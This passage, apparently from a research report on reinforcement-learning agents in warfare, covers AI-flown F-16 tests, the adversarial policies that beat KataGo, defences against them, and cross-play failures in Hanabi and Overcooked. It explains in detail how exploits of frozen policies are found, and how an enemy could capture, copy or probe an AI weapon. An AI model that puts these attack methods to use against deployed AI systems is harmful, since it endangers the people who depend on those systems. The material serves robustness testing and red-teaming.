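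The experiment compared three players. The scripted player followed human-written rules, such as attacking any enemy within range. The purely learned player used a trained policy to move each unit. In the hybrid, learned managers assigned each group of three units to an area, and scripts handled the moving and fighting. Each player fought the same scripted opponent in 100,000 test games for each of five sets of scenarios.

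| Player | Average score against the script |
|---|---|
| Scripted | −0.9 |
| Learned only | −603.4 |
| Hybrid | 490.0 |

The scripted player was fighting a copy of itself, so one would expect a score near zero. The learned player did terribly, but it had trained for only 10 million steps. If each step was one unit's move, that is roughly 55,000 to 85,000 full-length games, compared with the millions that AlphaZero played. The learned player was still improving when training stopped, and Black and Darken had not expected it to do well with so little training. Their earlier agents had succeeded on boards of up to five by five hexagons.

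The hybrid's impressive score doesn't show that the managers could handle an unfamiliar battle, because they trained on a cycle of ten scenarios and the tests reused those scenarios and the scripted opponent. The average over 100,000 games is very precise, but it only measures performance under those conditions. The managers may partly have learned how to beat one script, which attacks whenever it can. The hybrid's scores also ranged from 13 to 692 between sets of scenarios.

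The claim that reinforcement learning has yet to surpass hard-coded agents is too broad if applied to every combat simulation. The US Army Research Laboratory's trained system did better than a hand-written program, and Heron's agent beat a human pilot, but those were narrower problems, with one battle plan or one aircraft to control. The claim is more convincing for large simulations where a learned policy must control every unit, though even there the limit may be the amount of training.

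Some newer evidence supports the other side. A team at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg tested AI tactics in simulated naval combat and concluded that "AI-based coordination provides military value". In *Thinking Before Sinking*, a review of the study, Livsey (2025) welcomed the attempt to make such a system work but thought the results might be slightly less conclusive than the team believed.

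### AI agents in a real F-16

All of these results depend on the simulator being accurate, and engineers can check that only by trying the trained policy on real equipment. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which also ran the AlphaDogfight trials, did this with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft and to let AI agents fly it.

The first flights took place in December 2022, and the Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 of them in 16 days. ACE's agents practised dogfighting, while agents from one of the laboratory's own programmes fought at longer range, where pilots can't see each other. The opponents and weapons were simulated. The agents controlled a full-sized fighter and performed combat manoeuvres while staying inside the permitted airspace, so much of what they had learned in simulation carried over.

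DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major issues in live flight but did find some differences from the simulated results. Engineers could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. This was a form of replay with real aerodynamics, but it was slower and more expensive than simulation.

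In 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first such tests in the air. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight.

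The number of changed lines shows how much work people did between flights. It covers flight-critical software in general, so it doesn't measure how badly the learned policies transferred from simulation. OpenAI needed engineers to keep a policy working when Dota's rules changed, and the X-62A needed them even though its opponents were cooperating and the laws of physics stayed the same.

The team also limited the danger. Pilots on board could switch off the AI at any time. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to flying nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

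That is a good safety record, but it is weak statistical evidence. Counting each flight as one trial, 21 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 13%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is somewhat stronger because each flight included several exercises, but the software changed constantly, so the last flight didn't test the same system as the first. Neither Kohler nor DARPA gives a score for the dogfights, so the flights are evidence that an AI agent could fly safely close to another fighter, but not that it could beat a human pilot in the air.

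The tests also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The agents therefore didn't have to find an enemy who was trying to hide. Safety rules that keep aircraft far enough apart to avoid a collision also prevent testers from finding out which tactics work at closer range, and an agent trained in a simulator without that limit may have learned those tactics.

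Later programmes are moving towards harder problems. In its AI Reinforcements project, DARPA plans to have several agents fight together with incomplete information, in conditions that drift away from those in training. The US Air Force is preparing more F-16s for autonomy tests under its VENOM programme. In 2025 an AI agent from the German company Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in long-range practice engagements, with a pilot on board. Getting an agent into the air has also become quicker. One ACE team took a new type of neural network from training to live flight within six months. But reaching the first flight sooner doesn't provide the thousands of flights needed to find a rare exploit.

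### Drone footage and shared battlefield data

For cheap drones, it is partly true that modern war produces so much data that armies no longer depend on a few hundred trials. An army that flies 10,000 drones a month has about a 63% chance each month of meeting a one-in-10,000 event. Many of those drones carry cameras, and allies can share the footage.

OpenAI's Dota system played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games, while a million hours of video would come to about 114 years. But a policy can learn a lot from much less experience than the Dota system had if the examples are good. AlphaStar outranked most human players just by imitating recorded games.

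Those games came with a record of every command the player gave, but drone video shows only what was in front of the camera. Unless the army also stored the pilot's commands, a policy can't learn which action followed from which view, and the army will rarely have the enemy's commands. The recording also stops if jamming cuts the drone's video link, which is just when developers most need to know what happened.

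Combining several kinds of sensor fills some of the gaps, since a microphone might pick up a drone that the radar missed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Sharing data between allies helps less if they all use similar equipment. In the earlier example, where the defender saw only 600 of 1,000 drones, ten armies with the same radar would collect ten times as many records and still overestimate their success. Outsiders can't easily check the quality of any of these data because, as Wood and colleagues note, militaries classify many details of their systems.

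How much the data help depends on the task. A program can learn to recognise tanks under camouflage netting directly from drone footage, because the right answer doesn't depend on what the enemy intended or what would have happened otherwise. Training a policy to decide when to attack or retreat requires that information, which the data don't include.

Battlefield data may be most valuable for correcting simulators. If simulated interceptors hit 90% of their targets and real ones hit 60%, developers can look for the error, then run and restart millions of encounters in the improved simulator. The corrected simulator will still represent the enemy as it was when the army recorded the data.

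Combining simulation with live trials solves part of the problem with live trials, because confirming an exploit takes far fewer attempts than finding it. Suppose an army finds in 10 million simulated encounters that a drone can nearly always defeat an interceptor by braking hard, when the interceptor normally stops half of all drones. The army can then test hard braking with real aircraft. If braking made no difference, the chance of the drone getting through ten times out of ten would be about one in a thousand.

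An army can repeatedly test tricks against its own interceptors to find and fix their weaknesses before an enemy discovers them. To test a trick against the enemy's interceptors, the army would have to capture some, build an accurate copy, or try the trick in combat.

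## Strength against opponents who do not adapt

Lee Sedol played AlphaGo five times, and the Dota champions OG played OpenAI Five twice. A few games give people little chance to work out how an unfamiliar opponent plays, let alone find a weakness. The programs had played far more games, but mostly against themselves.

Opponents in self-play improve along with the learner, but both come out of the same training process, so they tend to have the same weaknesses. If neither copy ever tries a certain attack, neither practices stopping it, and neither loses a game because of it. After training, the developers deploy a frozen policy, so only the other side can adapt.

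The famous records of game-playing programs show how well they played against people who had little experience playing against them. An enemy with months to study an autonomous weapon might do much better against it than those players did against the programs.

### Exploitability

Exploitability, which came up in the jamming example, measures how a policy does in its worst case, against an opponent that has learned the best response to it. For a zero-sum game between two players, the definition in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) comes to this:

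E(π) = [max over σ of u(σ, π)] − v

Here π is the frozen policy, σ is any strategy the opponent might use, and u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result when it plays σ against π. The value v is what the opponent would average if both sides played ideally. For the defender who jammed band A too often, the first term was 60% and v was 50%.

Exploitability depends only on the most damaging opponent. A policy could beat 99 opponents out of 100 and still have the highest possible exploitability if the remaining one beat it every time. Tests against a fixed set of opponents can therefore mislead. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), they can reward brittle agents that have only learned those opponents' particular faults.

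In small games, a computer can calculate the best response to a policy exactly. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers have to estimate how often the best response would win. One method, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, is to freeze the policy, train a second program (the exploiter) against it until the exploiter stops improving, and record how often the exploiter wins. This win rate is a minimum, because a better exploiter might win more often.

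Freezing the policy makes the exploiter's task much easier. In ordinary self-play the opponent keeps changing, but against a frozen policy the same move in the same situation always has the same chance of working, so even a small network can learn what to do, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) explains. The paper describes exploiters trained against Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They won about one point per round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, but had more and more trouble with later versions. Extra self-play can therefore reduce exploitability, at least in a fairly small game.

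### What the match records measure

DeepMind's team tried to prevent players from studying AlphaStar. It played on StarCraft's public matchmaking system, which chose its opponents, and it used anonymous account names, as human players often do. It could meet only players who had agreed to take part in the experiment, but most had, so this didn't reveal which games were against AlphaStar. The team stopped a test of a half-trained version early because AlphaStar had lost its anonymity after 50 games. The team spread the final version's games over several accounts, partly to avoid identification.

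Vinyals and colleagues wanted to estimate AlphaStar's strength under "approximately stationary conditions", meaning against people who weren't adapting their play to it. This is a reasonable way to produce a rating, but, as they acknowledge, not to measure exploitability. The final version played only 30 rated games with each of the three races.

AlphaStar's league included exploiters that looked for its weaknesses, and they became less successful as training went on, which is some evidence that AlphaStar became more robust. But the exploiters came from the same project and began with the same imitation of human play, and a main exploiter returned to that starting point after each attempt. An outside team might look for weaknesses in other ways.

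MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019 is the closest these matches came to showing a person adapt. He had lost five games to AlphaStar's agents the month before, which gave him time to think about them. In the exhibition game he repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base, and it kept pulling its army back to deal with them. But he was playing the briefly trained prototype, so we can't tell how much of his win was due to what he had learned and how much to the agent being weaker.

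OpenAI Five faced many more people in its public games. Vinyals and colleagues describe its 99.4% win rate as beating 99.4% of online players, but the figure counts games, and a team could play more than once. The 42 wins against it came from 29 teams, so 13 were repeat wins. Some of those teams may have found a weakness, or they may simply have been good, but the totals don't show how they won.

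An average over thousands of games can also hide an exploit that an enemy in a war would use in every battle. If a team had discovered a trick on the last day and used it to beat OpenAI Five in nine out of ten games, those defeats would have lowered the system's overall win rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave an attacker the time to adapt that Lee Sedol and OG lacked. They trained adversarial policies against KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. An adversarial policy is trained only to beat one particular opponent, often by play that would fail against any other.

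The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves it ranked highest, but couldn't look at its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout, and the attacker could make only legal moves.

In training, the attacker played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

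The first attack tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker could then pass and win. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. On average, KataGo predicted at its last move that it would win by 134 points, and it lost by 86. KataGo had trained under the computer rules used to score these games. One could still call the attack an exploit of those rules, because human players would have agreed which stones were dead and scored the games differently.

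The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. The ban also created a new weakness, because in some positions a player loses stones by moving and should pass. Another attacker learned to set up such positions.

Training against the patched program produced the **cyclic attack**, which doesn't depend on passing. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attack goes like this:

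1. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo fails to see that the ring is in danger and plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human amateur could stop the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

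The cyclic attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, far more than it needs to play better than any human. Two ideal players who alternated colours would each win half their games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. More search made KataGo lose less often, but with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

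The attacker trained on about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and used about 14% as much computing. An earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of its games. But the attacker was a weak Go player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, a novice himself, beat it. The novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice, a cycle like the rock-paper-scissors ones in AlphaStar's league.

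People can use the attack too. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the public server KGS, a version of KataGo that others had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs.

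KataGo had been public for about three years by then, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used these attacks before. The team that found the weakness had set out to beat the program rather than practise with it.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. These tests address the objection that KataGo's developers never tried to make it robust and could fix the problem once they knew about it.

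**Training on examples of the attack.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer had it begin a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, but the researchers trained new attackers that beat it again. One used an unrelated trick, the "gift attack", which got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board then stopped it from capturing a stone in return. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the newer attacks to the training, and those attacks stopped working too. The researchers then adapted an older cyclic attacker to beat the updated program. This took the equivalent of 293 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics chip.

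Researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time when it had enough search, but the last attacker still found a way to beat KataGo.

KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played about as well as the best humans but had the same weakness.

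| Defended program | Against attacks it had seen | Against new or adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% to the gift attack (512 search steps) and 65% to an adapted cyclic attack (4,096 steps) |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | Lost 0% and 3% to those two attacks | Lost 75% to another cyclic attack (4,096 steps), and 56% with 65,536 steps |
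| KataGo after nine rounds | Lost a few per cent | Lost 59% to the last attacker (4,096 steps), and 42% with 65,536 steps |
| Vision transformer program | Had seen none | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker (512 steps) and 78% to an adapted one (65,536 steps) |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The researchers also trained two new attackers against the version that had gone through nine rounds. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the defended version used 512 search steps, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. However, the defended version had become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used the same amount of search.

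Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. They are similar enough that a person who learns to stop one can stop nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program explores little when its opponent chooses moves in exactly the same way.

Defending against attacks the researchers had already found took much less compute than finding them. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who wants to close every gap needs compute for the search as well as the repairs, whereas an enemy needs to find only one gap that is still open.

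Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other training methods could also produce more robust programs, and Tseng and colleagues see promise in training a population of players, as AlphaStar's league did. But Go should have been one of the easier games in which to build a robust program. KataGo was already far better than people, the attacker could only place stones or pass, and the defenders knew which attack to prepare for.

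### A fixed target and a motivated enemy

The impressive records of game-playing AI depended on opponents who had little time or reason to adapt. The attack on KataGo needed a target that stayed the same and someone determined to beat it, and both are easy to find in war. Its lesson therefore applies to war better than many others from games, which fail there because war lacks something the game result depended on.

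A weapon with a frozen policy can't adapt to an enemy's tactics until its owners update it. Armies have good reason to freeze policies, because they want to field the version they tested. The enemy has an obvious motive to find and exploit the policy's weaknesses, and its soldiers can do this without a computer, as Azerbaijan's use of decoy biplanes showed.

An exploit may also do more damage against machines than against people. If an army has 500 interceptors with the same policy, a trick that beats one will probably beat the others. Human crews also make predictable mistakes, but they differ from one another, and a crew that hears how another was fooled can change its behaviour that day, which an interceptor with a frozen policy can't do. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack.

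Search gave KataGo some protection, but KataGo still lost most of its games when it could search for an hour per move. Search is less useful to a weapon, because a gun defending against a missile has only seconds to respond.

### Can an enemy get enough access?

The attackers in Go could play about a million games against KataGo and query its network to find out what it would do in any position. An enemy that meets an interceptor only in combat can do neither, but it could try to capture, copy or probe the system.

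**Capture** gives the most access. Some drones will crash on the enemy's side with their software on board. If the enemy's engineers can run the policy on invented sensor data, they have roughly the access that Wang and colleagues had. Encryption might prevent this, or the crash might destroy the computer. The engineers would also need an accurate simulator of the drone's flight and sensors, which nobody needed for Go because the rules describe the game completely.

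**Copying** means practising on a substitute. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on a publicly available system and then use it on a secret one. They tested this with the cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The expert who had learned the attack did far better against unfamiliar programs, presumably because he understood the idea and could adjust it to their moves. An army should therefore worry if a system similar to its weapon is publicly available, even if the enemy never obtains the weapon itself.

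Building a substitute from observation alone looks much harder. In simpler simulated tasks, researchers have trained a network to imitate a policy by watching it, but this took tens of millions of steps, more than anyone will be able to observe in combat.

**Probing** means trying things against the real weapon. Blind probing is very unlikely to find rare exploits, for the same reason that an army's own live trials would probably miss them. An enemy with some idea of what to look for needs far fewer attempts. Suppose its engineers have 20 candidate tricks. One gets a drone through 90% of the time, and the others work 10% of the time, no better than ordinary flying. The engineers try each trick three times, using 60 cheap drones. The good trick has a 97% chance of succeeding at least twice, and each useless one has a chance of about 3%. About half the time, at least one of the 19 useless tricks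 will also succeed twice, but a few more flights would show that it doesn't work.

The ideas could come from the substitute, a captured drone's camera or a pilot's hunch. Defenders can also see the probes and may guess their purpose.

Faster methods for finding weak spots would help both sides. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does not need to train an attacker first. An army has complete access to its own weapons, so it can run such searches before the enemy can. It could also hire a separate team to attack them, the way Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo.

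An enemy also has options that no Go player has. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned by self-play, mostly in simplified forms of poker, against an attacker that could take away some of their moves. Within one family of poker games, the attacker was 2.2 times as effective as removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover. Jamming could do something similar to a drone by cutting the radio link it uses to call for support.

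The danger therefore depends a lot on how long a policy stays in service and how often the enemy meets it. If an army exports a weapon widely and leaves it unchanged for ten years, enemies will have many chances to capture and study it. They will have almost none if the weapon stays secret until a single surprise attack, and its results against opponents who haven't adapted may then be a fair guide to how it will perform.

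### Updating the policy

Updating an AI system regularly helps protect it, because an exploit may work on one version and not on the next. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later ones. But after KataGo's developer patched the program in 2024, adapting an attacker to the new version took 293 GPU-days, or about one day on 300 such GPUs. The speed at which each side adapts therefore matters, and for a weapon that includes the time needed to test the update and install it on every drone.

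A weapon could also keep learning during a war. Tseng and colleagues list this among the possible defences for Go, but adapting to an enemy's habits is risky because the enemy can change them. In the jamming example, suppose the attacker has been using band B 60% of the time. If the defender notices and jams band B on every mission, only 40% of missions succeed instead of 50%. But if the attacker then moves to band A, every mission succeeds, so the defender has risked fifty percentage points to gain ten. Jamming band B only 60% of the time would gain two points and risk ten. An enemy could also fake a habit to provoke a response.

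A player can compromise between ignoring an opponent's habits and relying on them. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* builds on one such compromise, called a restricted Nash response, in which the player prepares for an opponent that follows its apparent habit with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 moves the player from ignoring the habit and playing safely to relying on the habit completely. In a card game, the player can choose *p* according to how many hands it has seen. A weapon might see only a few attacks before it has to choose *p*, and its owners would not have tested the resulting policy.

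### The Mindgame tournament

Few public tests let people play a military AI often enough to learn its habits, but a tournament planned by the US Marine Corps might. In Marine Corps University's "Mindgame", due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, people will play digital wargames against an AI opponent. MeriTalk reports that one scenario is a battle between two aircraft carrier groups and the other involves a drone swarm. Members of the US and allied armed forces can apply, as can Defense Department civilians and contractors. The university will prefer people who already know the software, Command Professional Edition.

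The company Strategy Robot developed the AI opponent. The Marine Corps announcement, quoted at length in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026), describes it as using game theory and adjusting its strategy "as the game unfolds" rather than following a script. Players will also get a review tool, based on a large language model, that lets them ask questions about their finished games and look for ways to improve.

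Players can face the AI many times if there are enough software licences. They have to complete at least five games in each scenario, and their final score combines the averages of their five best results from each scenario. An online scoreboard and prizes give them a reason to keep trying. Four months is also much longer than the four days that OpenAI gave the public.

This is a reasonable way to look for any weakness in the AI that people can find. The clearest sign would be an odd tactic that wins repeatedly, spreads to other players and fails against human opponents. A general rise in scores would be weaker evidence, because players will also be getting used to the software and the two scenarios. The organisers could check for this by having some participants first play the same number of games against a scripted opponent. If those participants then do as well against the AI as people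 who have practised against it, the people who practised against the AI improved by learning the software rather than by learning about the AI.

The final table is hard to interpret because the scoring rule averages each player's best five games, which favours people who play more. If a player never improves and their scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, their average will be about 50 after five games but about 62 after 20, only because there are more games to choose from. The organisers would have to publish every game in sequence to show whether people learned anything.

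The announcement describes a program that "adjusts" during a game but doesn't specify whether anything carries over to the next one. If the program starts every game with the same policy, it would be a fixed target, even if it responds to events within each game. If it learns from one game to the next, or Strategy Robot updates it halfway through, an exploit that works in December might fail in March.

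A poor result for the AI would show that motivated people can beat this program in this software. They might do it by exploiting a fault in the simulation, which the organisers could check by changing the simulation and replaying the tactic. A strong result would leave open whether a program trained to attack the AI could beat it, because the tournament rules provide only for human players. KataGo held up through three years of public play before anyone trained a program to attack it. The Marine Corps could learn more about the AI's worst case by giving a frozen copy to a separate team after the tournament to train such a program.

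## What happens when separately built systems meet

An enemy with months to study a weapon can search for a trick that beats it. But two weapons can also interact in ways neither side expected, even on the first day of a crisis, before either side has had a chance to study the other's weapon.

Self-play is a poor guide to what happens when separately built weapons meet. In self-play, both sides run the same code in the same simulator, and each trains only against versions of the other. If the simulator's radar detects drones at ten kilometres, both sides learn to plan around that range. If one side tends to circle before it attacks, the other has trained against that habit millions of times. Hostile armies build their weapons in secret, with different sensors, simulators and rewards, and different guesses about how the other side will behave.

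Researchers study how separately built systems interact through cross-play, which pairs policies that were trained separately. Most of this work uses cooperative games, where all the players share one score. Opposing armies aren't partners, so the results should be applied to them with caution, but they are the clearest measurements of how much a policy can depend on having trained with the policies it meets.

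### Choosing the same lever

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever, say lever 3, and earn a point every time. A pair from another training run may settle on lever 7. If an agent from one pair then plays with an agent from the other, they earn nothing, although both played perfectly in training.

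Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Two agents that have not trained together should both pull it, because it is the only lever that stands out. If they guess among the other nine, they will match a ninth of the time and average about 0.11 points. Self-play never leads to the 0.9 lever, because agents that train together can always agree on one worth a full point.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. In the earlier jamming example, a defender that jams each band half the time holds any attacker to 50%, no matter who trained the attacker. The two sides don't need to agree on anything beforehand. This helps explain why AlphaZero could play well against Stockfish, which other people had built.

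But enemies can compete and still share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, a situation called a mixed-motive game. For example, two patrol drones from opposing sides may both need to avoid a collision. Suppose one side's drones have learned to swerve to their own right, and the other side's to their own left. When a drone from each side approaches the other head-on, both move to the same side and collide. Neither side would have seen this in training, where its own drones always missed one another.

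Designers can solve this particular problem by agreeing on a rule. Ships from all countries already follow the same rules about which way to turn when they meet head-on. Agreeing on a rule is harder when nobody has realised that the behaviour is a convention.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, and a perfect game scores 25. The game ends early if they play three wrong cards. A player can use a turn to give a hint, for example by pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Players can also agree that a hint means something more, such as "play your newest card".

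Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three training runs per design. They then paired each agent with the others trained by the same method, and each pair played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
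| Self-play with practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents scored nearly perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but only about a tenth as much with one another's partners. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean that its partner should discard its first card, while another took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card. All these agents came from one laboratory and learned in the same simulator, so they had far more in common than two armies' weapons would.

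Other-Play is a change to training that discourages such private codes. In each training game, the computer randomly relabels the colours for each player, so that one player's blue may be the other's red. An agent can't rely on blue meaning "discard" if its partner might see it as red. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), where J is the average score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

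Other-Play removes only codes that depend on the labels. One Other-Play agent still learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the computer shuffles the colours. Designers also have to tell the program which labels are interchangeable. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but much harder for the movements of an aircraft.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with a self-play agent and one with an Other-Play agent. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. An army that tests its weapon only against slightly different versions of that weapon could get a similarly misleading result.

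### Can agents learn to work with strangers?

Later methods have made the gap much smaller, though sometimes the agents score lower when they play with themselves. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes agents that avoid conventions. In three-player Hanabi, the paper reports that the basic version scored 20.52 with itself and 20.41 in cross-play, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. However, the cross-play partners had been trained by the same method. When the basic version played with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human play, the average score fell to 13.10.

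Most experiments test one team's code with different random numbers, but separate teams would write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated separate teams by varying the technical details of Other-Play. They trained 176 policies across 22 versions in the game Yokai and discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

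This helps companies that want their products to work together, because they can agree on a method without sharing code. Wolski and colleagues assume such an agreement and tested only one method in one game. Opposing armies would not normally agree on how to train their weapons. In a different task, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that most methods produced agents whose scores dropped sharply when they met agents trained by another method. Scores dropped much less for agents trained with the paper's own method, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

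Agents might also work out a shared plan during the encounter. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting separately trained agents observe what their partner is paying attention to and use that to settle on the same choice. Unlike a partner, an enemy has a reason to fake its attention. A drone could point its camera at one ship while preparing to attack another.

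### Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified two-player version. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The five kitchens have different layouts, some so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way.

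Agents trained through self-play delivered soup very efficiently with copies of themselves. They did much worse when paired with a program that imitated human players, and struggled to match even a simple agent that only imitated people. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with a human imitator as its partner, and it did much better.

Sixty people then played with the agents. The agent trained with a human imitator beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in the simulated tests. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned how the self-play agents behaved and adjusted to them.

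In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot. They waited for someone to deliver the soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on everyone walking the same way around. If the human came the other way, the two kept colliding until the human moved aside.

If two frozen policies get stuck like this, there may be no person to move aside. The programs that imitated humans sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a program act at random if it had been stuck in one place for three steps. That rule works well in a kitchen game, but few officers would want a weapon to act at random when it gets stuck.

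More varied training may help. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training an agent in many kitchens might teach it more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments and reports better cooperation than with earlier methods, including in a study with 73 people. An army could train its weapons against many kinds of simulated enemy, though it would have to guess which kinds to include.

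### Misread signals between enemies

Carroll and colleagues also explain why competitive games tend to hide the problem. Suppose a program in a competitive game can choose a move that earns it 3 points if its opponent responds well and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it might choose a move that earns both players 8 points if its partner responds well but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. The unexpected response helps the program in the competitive game but hurts it in the cooperative one.

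An enemy weapon that behaves strangely might simply lose, but this reasoning applies only if one's own policy is close to ideal and one side's loss is the other's gain. KataGo's losses to adversarial policies show that even a superhuman program's policy may not be close to ideal. The second condition isn't met if two drones collide when neither side wanted them to.

A weapon may also misinterpret the enemy's movements. Suppose an interceptor was trained against its own army's drones, which attacked 90% of the time after turning towards a ship. The enemy's drones turn towards every ship to photograph it, and only one in 20 then attacks. The interceptor still treats each turn as a sign of attack, so if 20 drones turn, it fires at all of them, including 19 that were only taking pictures. If other enemy drones attack without turning first, it may make the opposite mistake and not fire at them.

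The Hanabi agents made the same kind of mistake when they misinterpreted a stranger's hints. A signal that is completely reliable in training can mean something else, or nothing, when an outsider uses it, and this plausibly applies to weapons too. The size of the agents' drop in score, from 24 points to 2.5, doesn't predict how badly weapons would fail, because Hanabi depends on hints far more than air defence does.

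Some weapons depend much less on such signals. A ship's gun that tracks an incoming missile mostly needs to predict the missile's path. The danger is greater for a weapon that has to infer intentions, such as an interceptor that has to determine whether an approaching drone is about to attack.

### StarCraft tournaments between independent bots

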